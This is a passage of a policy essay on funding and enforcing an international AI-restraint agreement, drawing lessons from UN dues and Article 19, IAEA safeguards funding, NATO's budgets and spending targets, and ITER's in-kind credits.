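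Members would control exports of AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. If an outsider pursued dangerous research, members would tighten the export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation. The agreement would specify the forbidden steps and the penalty for each in advance, which would make the threat predictable. All members would apply the penalties together, so any retaliation would be spread across the membership and no country would suffer alone for having moved first. In extreme cases, the agreement would allow, but not require, members to treat dangerous research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defense.

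This is the clearest enforcement duty in any of the proposals, and it comes close to the automatic rule that makes exclusion credible. The agreement would take effect only when its signatories had at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population. The European Union and India together would roughly meet both tests. Before it took effect, governments could show they were willing to take part without provoking a superpower or giving up much.

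One problem is that joining would reduce a country's access to AI in the early years. Members would trade AI hardware and software with one another, but the strongest models come from the United States, followed by China, and members would have to restrict imports of those countries' AI services for as long as they stayed outside the club. The benefits of membership would grow only if the club did. The authors hope that a growing coalition will eventually make isolation so damaging that even the superpowers join.

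A superpower would have strong reasons to prevent that. The United States could threaten members one at a time or offer each a separate deal to leave, and the first version of the plan did not address this. Severe penalties for quitting might help, but they would also make governments more reluctant to sign. Some members could retaliate forcefully, as the Netherlands could by withholding its lithography machines.

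Many governments will probably prefer a more cautious course. In *Middle power AI agency* (2026), Brookings advises middle powers not to sever valuable partnerships or try to become self-sufficient, and considers physical and industrial AI their most realistic opening. According to the proposal itself, its threats may also weaken with time. A superpower that believed superintelligence was within reach might accept temporary but complete economic isolation in return for a chance of permanent dominance.

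### The price in sovereignty

Every condition on access gives someone outside a country a say in what its government does. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) warn that "sharing" may make recipients dependent. They fear that a leading state will use AI benefits as it has used foreign aid, to win influence and strengthen its own position, while recipients gain little ability to build or control AI themselves. They point to global health, where poorer countries supply genetic resources for research in rich countries but seldom receive the resulting products, such as those for use in a pandemic. The poorer countries handed over their resources first and had no good way to secure what they were due in return.

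A duty to enforce intrudes on a state more than a duty of restraint does. A state that accepts inspectors gives up some control over its own territory. One that must impose sanctions also lets others decide which countries it penalizes. Cutting off a distant country may be easy, but cutting off a neighbor that buys much of its exports or supplies its electricity could be ruinous. Conditions can also restrict a state's choice of partners. A draft American letter about Pax Silica, a US-led agreement on chips, minerals and AI, rules out joining "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post.

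The usual reply is that states with access to share would lose income and perhaps part of their lead by sharing it unconditionally, and would gain little security. Appeals to fairness have not changed this. Wiaterek and Snoeij themselves write that equitable distribution "barely influences decision-making", and they accept that a strategic approach may achieve something in the near term. States have been generous out of self-interest before, as when the United States helped rebuild Western Europe under the Marshall Plan partly because it wanted strong allies and customers. If the usual reply is right, poorer countries must choose between conditional access and whatever the market offers them.

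I think the reply answers a demand for unconditional sharing, but it justifies only conditions that improve security. A requirement to report smuggled chips clearly does, while a requirement to support the provider's wider foreign policy may gain the provider only obedience. A self-interested provider also has no reason to offer more than it must, so the terms will depend on what each recipient can refuse. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India could use its position as a very large market for American AI companies to demand better terms. A small country with few customers and no role in the chip supply chain would have to bargain as part of a group.

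None of these proposals deals with broken promises by providers as fully as it deals with violations by recipients. A country that gives up its own frontier program in return for API access has to trust the provider for years. If AI made the provider overwhelmingly powerful, it could stop sharing without consequences. Subsidized access might therefore be too little for a state with a serious program of its own. Such a state could reasonably ask for a share of power, such as a vote on how the provider develops and uses its most advanced systems, or for something valuable that it would keep if the provider reneged. O'Keefe sees the opposite danger, that a recipient might defect and keep shared chips or weights.

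Middle powers already depend on foreign AI, however, and refusing all conditions would not make them independent. Brookings wants them to have enough capacity and choice of suppliers to keep dependence from turning into "subordination". Lawfare reported in October 2026 that the US Commerce Department had used export controls that June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Foreign customers had no treaty that specified when access could be suspended or how to appeal. An agreement that published the grounds for suspension and gave recipients a vote could leave them less exposed than they are now, even if it also imposed duties on them.

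Much depends on who writes the terms. O'Keefe wants recipients "in the driver's seat" when members decide which benefits to offer, and well represented from the start in designing the whole package. The MIRI draft neither charges recipients dues nor gives them votes. A middle option would let a poor country meet most of its enforcement duty with a small payment set according to its income. The country would still have to keep its own territory free of dangerous projects, but it could keep its access to AI without having to break with a neighbor.

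## Fixed dues and lost votes: the United Nations

The United Nations has charged its members according to their income since its first budgets in the 1940s. A government agrees to these assessed contributions when it joins, and then owes its share of every budget, including the cost of work it opposes.

### How the UN divides the bill

According to the United Nations' *Committee on Contributions* page, the UN starts from each country's national income, averaged over three and six years and normally converted at market exchange rates. It then makes two adjustments for poorer countries. The first subtracts an eighth of a country's foreign debt from its income, as if the country were repaying the debt over eight years. The second applies to countries whose income per person is below the world average, and lowers their income by 80 percent of the shortfall.

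Suppose a country earns 1 percent of the world's income and has foreign debt equal to 40 percent of what it earns in a year. The debt adjustment takes off 5 percent, leaving 0.95 percent. If its income per person is half the world average, the second adjustment takes off 80 percent of that 50 percent gap, or 40 percent, leaving 0.57 percent. Other members make up the difference.

The last step limits each state's share of the budget to between 0.001 and 22 percent, and the least developed countries pay at most 0.01 percent. Only the United States pays the 22 percent maximum. The regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026), so a state paying the minimum owes about $34,500.

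Peacekeeping dues follow a separate scale. The least developed countries pay a tenth of their regular rate, and other developing countries get smaller discounts. The five permanent members of the Security Council, who can veto any mission, pay a surcharge to cover those discounts. In 2025 the surcharge was about 19 percent of each one's regular rate, according to United Nations figures, which raised their combined share from 52 to 62 percent.

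| State | Share of regular budget, 2025–2027 | Share of peacekeeping, 2025 | Approximate regular dues for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.000% | 26.158% | $759 million |
| China | 20.004% | 23.785% | $690 million |
| Japan | 6.930% | 6.930% | $239 million |
| United Kingdom | 3.991% | 4.745% | $138 million |
| France | 3.858% | 4.587% | $133 million |
| Russia | 2.094% | 2.490% | $72 million |
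| Afghanistan | 0.005% | 0.0005% | $172,500 |

The UN revises the scale every three years, so a country's dues follow its economy. China's share rose by 4.75 percentage points in the latest revision (The Japan Times, 2024). An AI agreement could also adopt the surcharge, charging more to states that hold a veto or are home to frontier developers.

### Articles 17 and 19 of the Charter

Article 17 of the UN Charter gives the General Assembly the power to approve the budget and divide the expenses among the members. Each state has one vote, however much it pays, and budget decisions need a two-thirds majority. In December 2024 the Assembly's budget committee approved the current scale of dues by 151 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. Russia voted against the scale but still owes its 2.094 percent share.

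Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly when its arrears equal or exceed what it owed for the preceding two full years. The Secretary-General does not decide this, as the Secretary-General's spokesperson stressed in January 2026 (China Daily, 2026). The vote lapses automatically under the Charter, and the Assembly can restore it only if the failure to pay was beyond the member's control. On paper, an automatic rule like this should make a threat of exclusion credible.

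The rule allows a good deal of debt, however. A state with dues of 100 a year that pays nothing owes 200 after two years and loses its vote. It reaches that limit after four years if it pays half its dues, and after twenty years if it pays 90 percent. A state that pays nothing in the first year, 1 in the second and the full 100 every year after that will stay 199 in arrears and never lose its vote. The UN charges no interest, so that state has borrowed almost two years' dues for free, with no repayment date.

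Article 19 also doesn't penalize late payment within the year. China, the UN's second-largest contributor, paid its 2024 dues in full on December 27 and its 2025 dues on October 29, according to Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026). China was never close to losing its vote, even though the UN had to run for most of both years without China's full dues.

### The court case and the session without votes

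The first major test concerned peacekeeping. The General Assembly sent a force to Egypt after the Suez crisis of 1956, and the Security Council authorized another for the Congo in 1960. The Assembly billed all members for both. The Soviet Union refused to pay for either, arguing that only the Security Council could decide on such forces and their financing. France refused to pay for the Congo force.

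The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether these costs were "expenses of the Organization" under Article 17. In *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), the court advised by nine votes to five that they were. It found that Article 17 was not limited to routine administration. The Charter gives the Security Council "primary" responsibility for peace, which the court said was not exclusive. Only the Council can order coercive action against a state, but the court found that neither operation was such action. The court also presumed that money spent to fulfill one of the UN's purposes was an expense of the organization, even if the wrong UN organ had authorized it.

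The court's president, Bohdan Winiarski, dissented. He thought a loyal member might have no way to protest an unlawful majority decision except to refuse to pay for it. The same dispute could easily arise over AI. If a majority voted to fund covert searches for hidden data centers, a member that thought the searches illegal would have to pay for them or go into arrears.

The opinion was advisory, but the Assembly accepted it in December 1962, which seemed to settle the law. By 1964 the Soviet Union and several of its allies had passed the two-year limit, and France followed in January 1965. The United States wanted the penalty applied. Many other members feared that the Soviet Union would leave the UN, so the Assembly spent its 1964–65 session making decisions by consensus, almost entirely without voting, to avoid the question of who had lost the right to vote. When Albania forced a vote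 in February 1965, the United States let it go ahead as a procedural matter.

In August 1965 the United States gave up trying to have Article 19 enforced. Its ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, said that if other members could make exceptions to the duty to pay, the United States reserved the same option for itself. Members had kept the automatic rule from operating by suspending votes in the General Assembly, without amending Article 19 or formally waiving it.

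### The American arrears

The United States has used that option often. It pays some dues about a year late, a practice that an earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* traces to withholding under President Reagan. Since 1994 Congress has also capped U.S. peacekeeping payments at 25 percent of the peacekeeping budget, while the UN bills the United States for 26.15 percent. On a budget of $5.4 billion, the gap is about $62 million a year. At that rate, unpaid dues from the cap alone would take about 70 years to reach the Article 19 limit.

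By the late 1990s, the United States owed the UN enough to put its vote in the General Assembly at risk. Congress agreed in 1999 to pay much of the debt in installments if the UN met certain conditions, including a smaller American share of the budget. In December 2000 the Assembly lowered the ceiling on any one member's share from 25 to 22 percent. The United States, the largest debtor, had used its arrears to get a lower share, and other members made up the difference.

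The present crisis is worse. The United States paid nothing toward the regular budget in 2025, according to congressional testimony by Yeo (2026), who leads an American group that campaigns for UN funding. In January 2026 the country owed that budget $2.196 billion, including the new year's dues, according to UN officials cited by the Florida broadcaster WOKV. It had paid about $160 million by February and paid another $725 million in September, reducing the debt to $1.31 billion. In October, India complained that a single member owed more than 90 percent of all regular-budget arrears, according to The New Indian Express' *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026).

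The United States still has its vote but is close to losing it. The Congressional Research Service puts its peacekeeping arrears at $2.95 billion on September 30, 2026, which brings its total arrears to $4.26 billion. At current rates, it owes about $0.76 billion a year to the regular budget and $1.41 billion for peacekeeping, so the limit of two years' dues is about $4.34 billion. By this rough count, the country was some $80 million below the limit. The official test in January 2027 will use the actual bills for 2025 and 2026 and include any payments and new bills in between, so the United States could keep or lose its vote.

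Eugene Chen anticipated this in *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?* (2025), an analysis for the newsletter casquebleu. He estimated that American arrears might exceed $5.3 billion in 2026, and that the country might have to pay about $1 billion to keep its vote. Its reported payments this year total about $987 million, including $102 million for peacekeeping. The closeness of the two figures may be a coincidence. If not, Article 19 puts some pressure even on a superpower, but it limits the debt to about two years' dues and does little to collect what is owed.

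Chen expected the United States to lose its vote in 2027 or 2028 anyway, and to accept the loss. Article 19 covers only the General Assembly, so the United States would keep its seat and veto in the Security Council, which makes the UN's binding decisions on sanctions and the use of force.

### The cash crisis and the states without a vote

Unpaid regular dues reached a record $1.568 billion at the end of 2025, more than double the amount a year earlier. In May 2026 the UN's head of management, Catherine Pollard, warned that the regular budget would run out of cash in mid-August, the United Nations reported. The UN had already begun cutting the personnel of its peacekeeping missions by a quarter in October 2025, which Yeo says meant more than 13,000 people.

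One of the UN's own rules made the shortage worse. If the UN billed its members for 100 and collected 80, it would cut spending to 80. The rule would then treat the other 20 as unspent money, which the UN had to credit against members' future bills even though it had never received it. The next year's income would therefore fall short even if every member paid what it was billed. The General Assembly suspended this practice at the end of June 2026, and its president, Annalena Baerbock, said the vote had averted "imminent financial collapse", according to UN News (2026). The suspension is a four-year trial, and Human Rights Watch expects the crisis to last as long as the United States and China do not pay in full and on time (*UN Takes Key Step to Ease Financial Crisis*, 2026).

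The countries that lose their votes are mostly small or poor. Ten were over the limit in January 2025, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 13 January 2025 from the Secretary-General* (2025). A list that Secretary-General Guterres sent to the Assembly the next month shows that the Republic of the Congo needed to pay only $11,454 to get below it, Grenada $16,001 and Cabo Verde $31,561. Grenada and Cabo Verde paid within weeks. By June only Afghanistan, Bolivia, São Tomé and Príncipe, and Venezuela were still over the limit.

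The list Guterres sent that September included the same four countries. The UN General Assembly then agreed that Bolivia and São Tomé and Príncipe could not help their arrears and let them vote, which left Afghanistan and Venezuela without a vote. Venezuela still had none in January 2026. It owes the equivalent of nearly 16 years' dues, according to ISHR, a human rights organization in Geneva, so its debt grew for more than a decade without the penalty getting it to pay.

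Lost votes are common elsewhere too. The International Seabed Authority's *Letter dated 15 May 2026 from the Secretary-General* (2026) reports that 46 of the deep-sea mining regulator's members, more than a quarter, are over a similar limit. The penalty seems to work best on a government that has the money, owes little and has not got around to paying.

### Paying for nuclear inspectors

The closest precedent for funding an AI inspectorate is the way the International Atomic Energy Agency pays for its nuclear inspections, known as safeguards. Under the agency's statute, all members share the cost of safeguards on a scale modeled on the UN's. Safeguards take up more than a third of the agency's regular budget, and the United States pays about a quarter of that budget. For decades the agency charged poorer members a reduced rate for safeguards.

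Under this arrangement, a state under suspicion cannot stop an inspection by withholding a donation, and as a member it owes part of the cost of its own inspection. But the members also control the total budget, and since the 1980s they have mostly kept its growth after inflation close to zero, although the amount of nuclear material under safeguards has kept rising. When the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran gave inspectors much more work, the agency relied heavily on voluntary contributions to pay for it.

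Technical cooperation, the benefit many poorer members joined for, depends mainly on voluntary contributions. Developing countries have long complained that the agency's funding for helping them is much less secure than its funding for inspecting them. Under an AI agreement, a government would probably be just as unhappy to owe fixed dues for inspectors while its promised computing time depended on each year's donations. Paying for both from the same assessed budget would avoid this but increase the dues.

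Under the agency's statute, a member two years in arrears loses its vote, as at the UN. If a state violates its safeguards obligations, the agency's board can cut off assistance and demand the return of materials and equipment. So even in the nuclear case, the threat of losing technology is used to enforce restraint, not the payment of dues.

### Dues for AI enforcement

An AI inspectorate would not cost most states much. If it had a budget of $500 million a year and divided it among states by the UN scale, the United States would owe $110 million, China $100 million and Japan about $35 million. A state paying the minimum rate would owe $5,000, less than a fifth of the price of one H100 chip. Few governments could therefore excuse missed payments by saying they could not afford them.

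Paying these dues would not oblige a government to take any other part in enforcement. UN members, similarly, must help pay for peacekeeping but don't have to send troops. Article 43 of the Charter foresaw agreements under which members would place troops at the Security Council's disposal, but no state ever concluded one. The UN still has more than 44,000 peacekeepers from over 110 countries, so money from dues can attract volunteers by covering their costs. It might do the same for governments willing to lend inspectors, but probably not for sanctions, where the main burden is lost trade and retaliation.

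If an AI inspectorate used the UN scale, the United States and China would pay 42 percent of its budget, so it would depend on the two countries it most needed to inspect. Under the draft superintelligence treaty, which leaves the regular budget to Council members, it would at first depend on those two countries completely. A two-year grace period would be dangerous because a country could withhold money from the inspectorate for far longer than the six months that Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company would need to catch up with a paused United States. Collecting dues in advance and keeping a large cash reserve would help more than a harsher penalty two years later.

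For most members, losing access to frontier models or chips would still be a much stronger penalty than losing a vote. Each member has one of 193 votes in the General Assembly, and most of the Assembly's resolutions are not binding. Businesses and ministries use AI every day, so a government would notice the loss of access at once. A state that owes the minimum would keep paying as long as it valued access at more than $5,000 a year.

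A state that loses its vote cannot get it from anyone else, which is a vote's one advantage over access to AI. In the ten-state model's terms, a vote has low value but no leakage, while access to AI is worth far more but some of that value leaks. Cutting off a country's hospitals from AI over a debt of $11,454 would be absurd. A workable rule would need an exemption like Bolivia's for states that cannot pay, and perhaps a first step that stops only new chip purchases.

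The large payers are harder to pressure. The United States and China have their own frontier models, so a threat to withhold models would mean little to either. A threat to withhold chips would be stronger, because American developers depend on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines. But Taiwan and the Netherlands would then have to punish the United States over unpaid dues, and in 1964 UN members would not even take away the Soviet Union's vote. China would lose less if chips were withheld, because American export controls already limit the chips it can buy.

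Tying access to dues would also reward countries only for paying. A country could pay on time, keep its access and still let smuggled chips through its ports. If payment were the only duty measured, governments might think that paying, whether in money or in staff and equipment, excused them from their other duties. To get a country to stop smuggled chips, the agreement would have to tie access to what its customs officers do.

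## NATO: common budgets and national spending targets

NATO, the military alliance of 32 North American and European states, has two separate systems for sharing costs. Under common funding, allies pay agreed shares into joint budgets. Under the spending targets, each ally promises to spend a set percentage of its GDP on defense, nearly all of it on its own armed forces. A country that misses its target owes NATO no money, although politicians often describe both systems as paying NATO. Enforcing AI restraint would probably take both systems, because dues can pay for inspectors but only national governments can run customs services.

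### The joint budgets

NATO's common funding has three parts. For 2026, NATO (2025) set the civil budget, which funds its headquarters, at €528.2 million and the military budget, which funds its command structure, at €2.42 billion. The third part, the Security Investment Programme, pays for facilities that allies share. SIPRI's *NATO’s direct funding arrangements* gives the example of a $285 million depot at Powidz in Poland, which the programme partly funded so that munitions and equipment would already be on NATO's eastern flank in a crisis.

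NATO's three common budgets totaled about €4.6 billion, or $5.2 billion, in 2025, according to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026). That was less than 0.4 percent of the $1.4 trillion that allies spent on defense. The United States pays about 14.9 percent of common funding. Kyiv Post (2026) puts the U.S. contribution for 2026 at roughly $790 million, which implies total common funding of about $5.3 billion.

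Allies' shares of NATO's common budgets start from national income, but the allies bargain over them. The United States used to pay about 22 percent. In 2019 the allies agreed to lower its share to about 16 percent, the same as Germany's, and most of the others made up the difference. France refused to pay more and kept its old share. In 2024 and 2025 the United States and Germany each paid 15.9 percent, the United Kingdom 11 percent, France 10.2 percent and Italy 8.5 percent. The United States had 52 percent of the allies' combined GDP in 2025, according to Airforce Technology (2026), so a strictly proportional formula would charge it more than three times what it paid.

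Allies pay their contributions to NATO's common budgets far more reliably than UN members pay their dues. One reason is that the sums are small. The American contribution is less than 0.1 percent of American defense spending, and the other allies' combined contributions are about 0.8 percent of theirs. Another reason is that the North Atlantic Council, in which every ally has a seat, approves spending by consensus, so no ally gets a bill for something it voted against, as the Soviet Union did for the UN force in the Congo.

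Allies also know years ahead what NATO will ask them for. NATO's *The 2025-2029 Common Funding Resource Plan* (2024) describes how military commands, the countries that host projects and NATO's civilian staff submit their needs, and how a planning board combines these needs into a five-year plan for the Council. A single ally can block an increase, but the budgets have still grown. In July 2026 the Council raised the ceiling to as much as €6.5 billion for 2027 and approved a €27 billion program for fuel supplies, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO approves 27 billion euros for fuel infrastructure* (2026).

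### Why larger allies carry more

Olson and Richard Zeckhauser explained in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966) why allies behave differently when each sets its own spending. Forces that deter an attack on one ally also protect its neighbors, so deterrence is a public good within the alliance. A large country has more to protect, so it buys more defense, and this already supplies most of what a small ally wants.

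Suppose an alliance has two members, one nine times as large as the other, and a unit of defense costs 10. The large ally values one more unit at 90 divided by the number of units the alliance has, and the small ally values it at 10 divided by that number. The large ally buys nine units and stops because another would be worth no more to it than the price. The small ally would buy one unit if it were alone, but because the alliance already has nine, it buys none. It therefore pays nothing, although it has a tenth of the alliance's wealth. The alliance also has too little defense, because the two allies together would gain from a tenth unit.

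If the two allies split the cost of every unit nine to one, the large ally pays 9 per unit and wants ten units, because the tenth is worth 90 divided by 10, or 9, to it. The small ally pays 1 per unit and also wants ten. They agree on the right amount, and neither can save money by waiting for the other. Olson and Zeckhauser recommended sharing the cost of additional defense for this reason. NATO's common funding works roughly this way, but it covers less than 0.4 percent of allied defense spending.

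Olson and Zeckhauser found that in 1964, allies with larger economies tended to spend a larger percentage of their income on defense. Later tests have given mixed results. Todd Sandler and James Murdoch (2000) found little sign of this pattern in the 1990s. One explanation is that armies also do things that benefit only their own country, such as guarding its coast, and no ally will do those for it. Sandler and Hirofumi Shimizu (2014) found the pattern again from 2004 onward. Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer (2015) found that the smaller allies free-ride on the United States, but that how much they do so has no clear relation to their size.

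In 2025 the United States accounted for 60 percent of allied defense spending, Airforce Technology reports, so relative to GDP it spent about 1.4 times as much as the other allies, though some of that money pays for forces in Asia. The allies that now spend the largest shares of GDP are Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia and Poland, which all border Russia, so fear of attack seems to predict spending better than a country's size does.

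Dangerous AI has no such front line. It could harm countries far from the laboratory that built it as much as those nearby, so no group of small states has an obvious reason to do more than its share. Without a rule for dividing the work, the United States and China would probably do most of it.

### From 2 percent to 5 percent

NATO's defense ministers first agreed on a guideline of 2 percent of GDP for defense spending in 2006. Its leaders adopted the guideline at a summit in Wales in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, and replaced it with a two-part target of 5 percent at The Hague in 2025.

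| | Wales, 2014 | The Hague, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Core defense | 2% of GDP | 3.5% of GDP |
| Broader security | No target | Up to 1.5% of GDP |
| Deadline | 2024 | 2035, with a review in 2029 |
| Annual plans for reaching the target | Not required | Required |
| Formal penalty for missing it | None | None |

NATO (2026) defines core defense in detail. The definition includes military pensions, ammunition stockpiles and research that fails to produce a weapon, but excludes civil defense. The broader category is much looser, covering infrastructure, computer networks, civil preparedness and support for the defense industry. Italian officials suggested in 2025 that a planned €13.5 billion bridge to Sicily might count toward it. NATO's published figures do not track the broader category, according to *Defence Spending* (2026) by ICDS, an Estonian research institute.

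Three allies met the 2 percent guideline in 2014 and seven in 2022. Early estimates for 2025 showed all 31 allies with armed forces meeting it. NATO's revised figures, based on actual spending instead of governments' plans, showed Czechia at 1.86 percent, Slovenia at 1.57 and Albania at 1.48. If an AI agreement relied on members' budget plans, full compliance could likewise be announced too early.

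For 2026, NATO expects five allies to exceed 3.5 percent on core defense:

- Lithuania, at 5.33 percent
- Estonia, at 5.11 percent
- Latvia, at 4.92 percent
- Poland, at 4.68 percent
- Greece, at 3.65 percent

The United States, Denmark, Norway and Sweden come next, at more than 3 percent. Ten allies are barely above 2 percent, and Slovenia is expected to be the only one below it, although ICDS warns that Czechia could also fall short.

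Spain negotiated an exemption from the 5 percent commitment before the Hague summit, arguing that it could supply the forces NATO had asked of it for about 2.1 percent of GDP. This is a serious objection, because a percentage of GDP measures spending, not military capability. But other allies cannot easily check Spain's figure, and any government that dislikes the target could make the same claim. Spain restated its opposition in July 2026.

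NATO's 2026 summit in Ankara left the spending targets unchanged. In *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026), NATO leaders announced more than $50 billion in new arms purchases and pledged €70 billion in military support for Ukraine in 2026. They also agreed to adopt "powerful AI models", weeks after Washington had shown that it could withdraw such models from foreign users. The declaration attaches no consequence to missing a spending target. According to ICDS's *NATO After Ankara* (2026), the European allies mainly wanted to avoid a public argument with the United States.

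Spending has nevertheless risen quickly. CSIS calculates that European allies and Canada increased theirs by 33 percent in real terms between 2014 and 2022, or about 3.6 percent a year, and by 54 percent from 2022 to 2025, or more than 15 percent a year. The target stayed at 2 percent for nearly all of that time; the change in 2022 was Russia's invasion of Ukraine. American pressure may explain some of the nearly 20 percent rise in 2025, after President Trump returned to office, but spending had grown by about 13 percent a year in the previous two years. The 2 percent target gave governments a common figure to aim for, but most of them reached it only once they felt threatened.

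### What happens to an ally that misses its target

NATO does nothing to an ally that misses the spending target beyond publishing the figures. The North Atlantic Treaty has no procedure for suspending or expelling a member, and an ally below the target keeps its full say in decisions. Any penalty has to come from other governments, which in practice means the United States.

Trump said in March 2025, "If they don't pay, I'm not going to defend them." After the Hague summit, he threatened to make Spain pay twice as much through a trade deal. But Spain negotiates trade as part of the European Union, so he could not easily single it out.

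A year later The Telegraph reported, from unnamed sources, that Trump was considering a "pay-to-play" model for the alliance. According to RBC-Ukraine's *'Pay to play'* (2026), allies that spent less than 5 percent would lose their votes on joint missions, new members and budgets, and might lose American protection. UNN's *Trump prepares 'pay-to-play' model for NATO, will affect Article 5* adds that they could also lose their say in applying Article 5, the promise of mutual defense. The allies' refusal to send warships to the Strait of Hormuz during the American and Israeli war with Iran seems to have prompted the idea more than money did, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *The Telegraph* (2026).

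The voting rule would have been hard to adopt because NATO decides by consensus, so the allies that stood to lose their votes would have had to agree. Even if every ally could add the full 1.5 percent for broader security to its core spending, only five would reach 5 percent in 2026, and the United States would not be one of them. But the United States could withdraw protection without any other ally's consent, because Article 5 obliges each ally to take "such action as it deems necessary".

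In June 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, announced a six-month review of American forces in Europe. "Some countries will fail and others will pass with flying colors," he said (Cook, 2026, *Hegseth appears out of step in criticisms of NATO allies*). He also threatened to reduce American dues if other allies did not spend "with urgency", which would use common funding to punish allies for falling short of the spending targets. The threat is weak because the other allies could replace all $790 million of American dues by raising their defense spending by about 0.14 percent. The cut also could not single anyone out, because the headquarters serves high spenders such as Poland as much as low spenders such as Spain.

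The grounds for punishment soon became unclear. According to *US defense review presses NATO allies* (Cook, 2026), the Pentagon asked allies in a questionnaire how they would take over Europe's defense, but also whether American forces could use their bases and airspace freely. *Exclusive-Pentagon's NATO review preparing troop options for Hegseth by November 6* (Stewart, 2026) reported that allies feared the review would punish countries that had not supported the war against Iran. When the grounds for punishment are unclear, a government cannot tell whether a larger defense budget will protect it.

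By November, allies expected the United States to withdraw about 5,000 of its roughly 80,000 troops in Europe instead of the 25,000 they had feared. The Straits Times' *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* (2026) gives two reasons: Washington was pleased with the rise in allied spending, and the Pentagon had realized how much it needed its European bases for operations in the Middle East. Congress had also barred the Pentagon from going below 76,000 troops without consulting allies and analyzing the risks. Most of the cuts would fall on Germany, even though Pentagon officials had praised its efforts.

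On December 5 Hegseth said that the Pentagon would speed up the shift to "NATO 3.0", in which Europeans take primary responsibility for their own non-nuclear defense, according to Kommersant's *Хегсет рассказал о планах США ускорить переход к «НАТО 3.0»* (2026). The United States would keep the bases it needs for operations elsewhere. The threat of withdrawal may well have increased European spending, but the United States could not carry it out fully without losing those bases.

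### Withholding defense and withholding AI

Refusing to defend one ally endangers the others. American destroyers operating from Rota, on Spain's southern coast, are part of NATO's missile defense. If the United States removed them to punish Spain, it would weaken protection for countries that had met every target. If it let an attacker take an ally's territory, the attacker could use that territory against that ally's neighbors.

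The damage to deterrence could be worse. Russia would have to wonder whether America's promise to Poland was any firmer than its promise to Spain. Poland could spend 4.68 percent of GDP on defense and still be less safe because of a dispute over Spanish spending. Rachel Ellehuus, head of the Royal United Services Institute in London and a former senior American adviser at NATO, told Cook that tying forces to performance "telegraphs to adversaries that U.S. security commitments have a price tag".

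A provider can end one country's API access without making the model worse for other countries. This makes ending access a fairer and more credible penalty than abandoning an ally.

Cutting off a country's access to advanced AI could still endanger other countries. If the country uses frontier models to find and fix flaws in its software, losing them could leave its networks open to criminals, who could use those networks to attack its neighbors. The country may also stop admitting inspectors, which would make everyone less safe. An AI agreement could avoid much of this by suspending commercial access first and leaving cyber defense and inspection tools in place.

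### Dividing the work of AI enforcement

A joint budget suits tasks that one organization can do for everyone at a cost members can estimate in advance. Members have to do the work themselves when it depends on their own laws, borders or secrets.

| Task | Who should pay | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and their laboratories | Joint budget | All members need to trust the results |
| Register of AI chips | Joint budget | Separate national lists would miss chips that cross borders |
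| Satellite images and shared monitoring | Joint budget | One purchase can serve every member |
| Cameras and secure rooms at inspected sites | Joint budget, with the host's help | Poor hosts may be unable to afford them |
| Export licensing and customs checks | Each state | Only the state has the legal power |
| Intelligence on hidden projects | Each state | Agencies will not pool their sources |
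| Sanctions | Each state | The main cost is lost trade |

NATO's consensus rule would be dangerous for the joint budget of an AI inspectorate. NATO's members are allies, but the inspectorate would have to inspect rivals, and any of them could cut off its funding by blocking the next budget. Members could require consensus to increase the budget but let the existing one continue, adjusted for inflation, if they fail to agree. A state that wanted weaker inspections would then have to persuade the others to cut the inspectorate's funding.

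A spending target like NATO's would work poorly for the national tasks. Suppose each member had to spend 0.01 percent of GDP on enforcement. A country with a trillion-dollar economy could meet the target by spending $100 million on an export-control office that never stopped a shipment. The Netherlands could refuse billions of euros in sales of chipmaking machines, a contribution other countries could not replace, and get almost no credit because lost sales do not appear in a government's budget.

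NATO partly avoids this problem by also giving each ally capability targets, which specify the forces it should be able to supply. An AI agreement could similarly require a chip-exporting state to check where a fixed proportion of its exported chips end up, and a state with large ports to answer other members' questions about suspicious cargo within a set number of days. Members would still need a way to compare these efforts with one another and with cash contributions. But unlike a spending target set as a percentage of GDP, these duties specify work that an outsider can check, so a member that lost access for neglecting them would know how to regain it.

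## Counting contributions made in kind

An in-kind contribution is staff, equipment, data or services that a state supplies instead of money. Enforcing AI restraint would take many of them, such as customs officers who trace chips, inspectors on loan, and land and power for a monitoring site. A state that runs such a site and also pays full dues gives more than a neighbor that only pays. If the agreement gives no credit for the site, governments will have little reason to contribute anything but money. But to give credit, members must first agree on what the site is worth in money.

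Together, the proposals by O'Keefe, Amodei, and Scher and colleagues call for intelligence, police work, chip registers and access for inspectors, but none sets a rate for crediting this work against what a member owes. Organizations that deal with fusion research, nuclear testing and peacekeeping have had to set such rates.

### ITER: values fixed in advance

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Europe is responsible for 45.46 percent of the construction, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States for 9.09 percent each, according to the ITER Organization's *2024 Financial Report* (2025). Those six members supply nine-tenths of their shares in kind, mostly as reactor parts, and the rest in cash.

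Each package of parts has an agreed value in ITER's unit of account, which equaled $1,000 in January 1989. ITER adjusts the unit for inflation every year, and in 2024 it was worth €2,082.08. A member earns units when ITER confirms that the member has reached an agreed milestone. By the end of 2024, China had earned 190,038 units and the United States 110,427, although they owe equal shares.

A member that builds a part worth 1,000 units earns 1,000 units whether the work costs it €1 million or €5 million. It therefore has a strong reason to control its costs, but it also bears the whole risk of a bad estimate. GAO's *Fusion Energy* (2014), an audit for the US Congress, found that the expected cost of the American contribution had risen from $1.122 billion to $3.915 billion, although the American share of the project was still about 9 percent.

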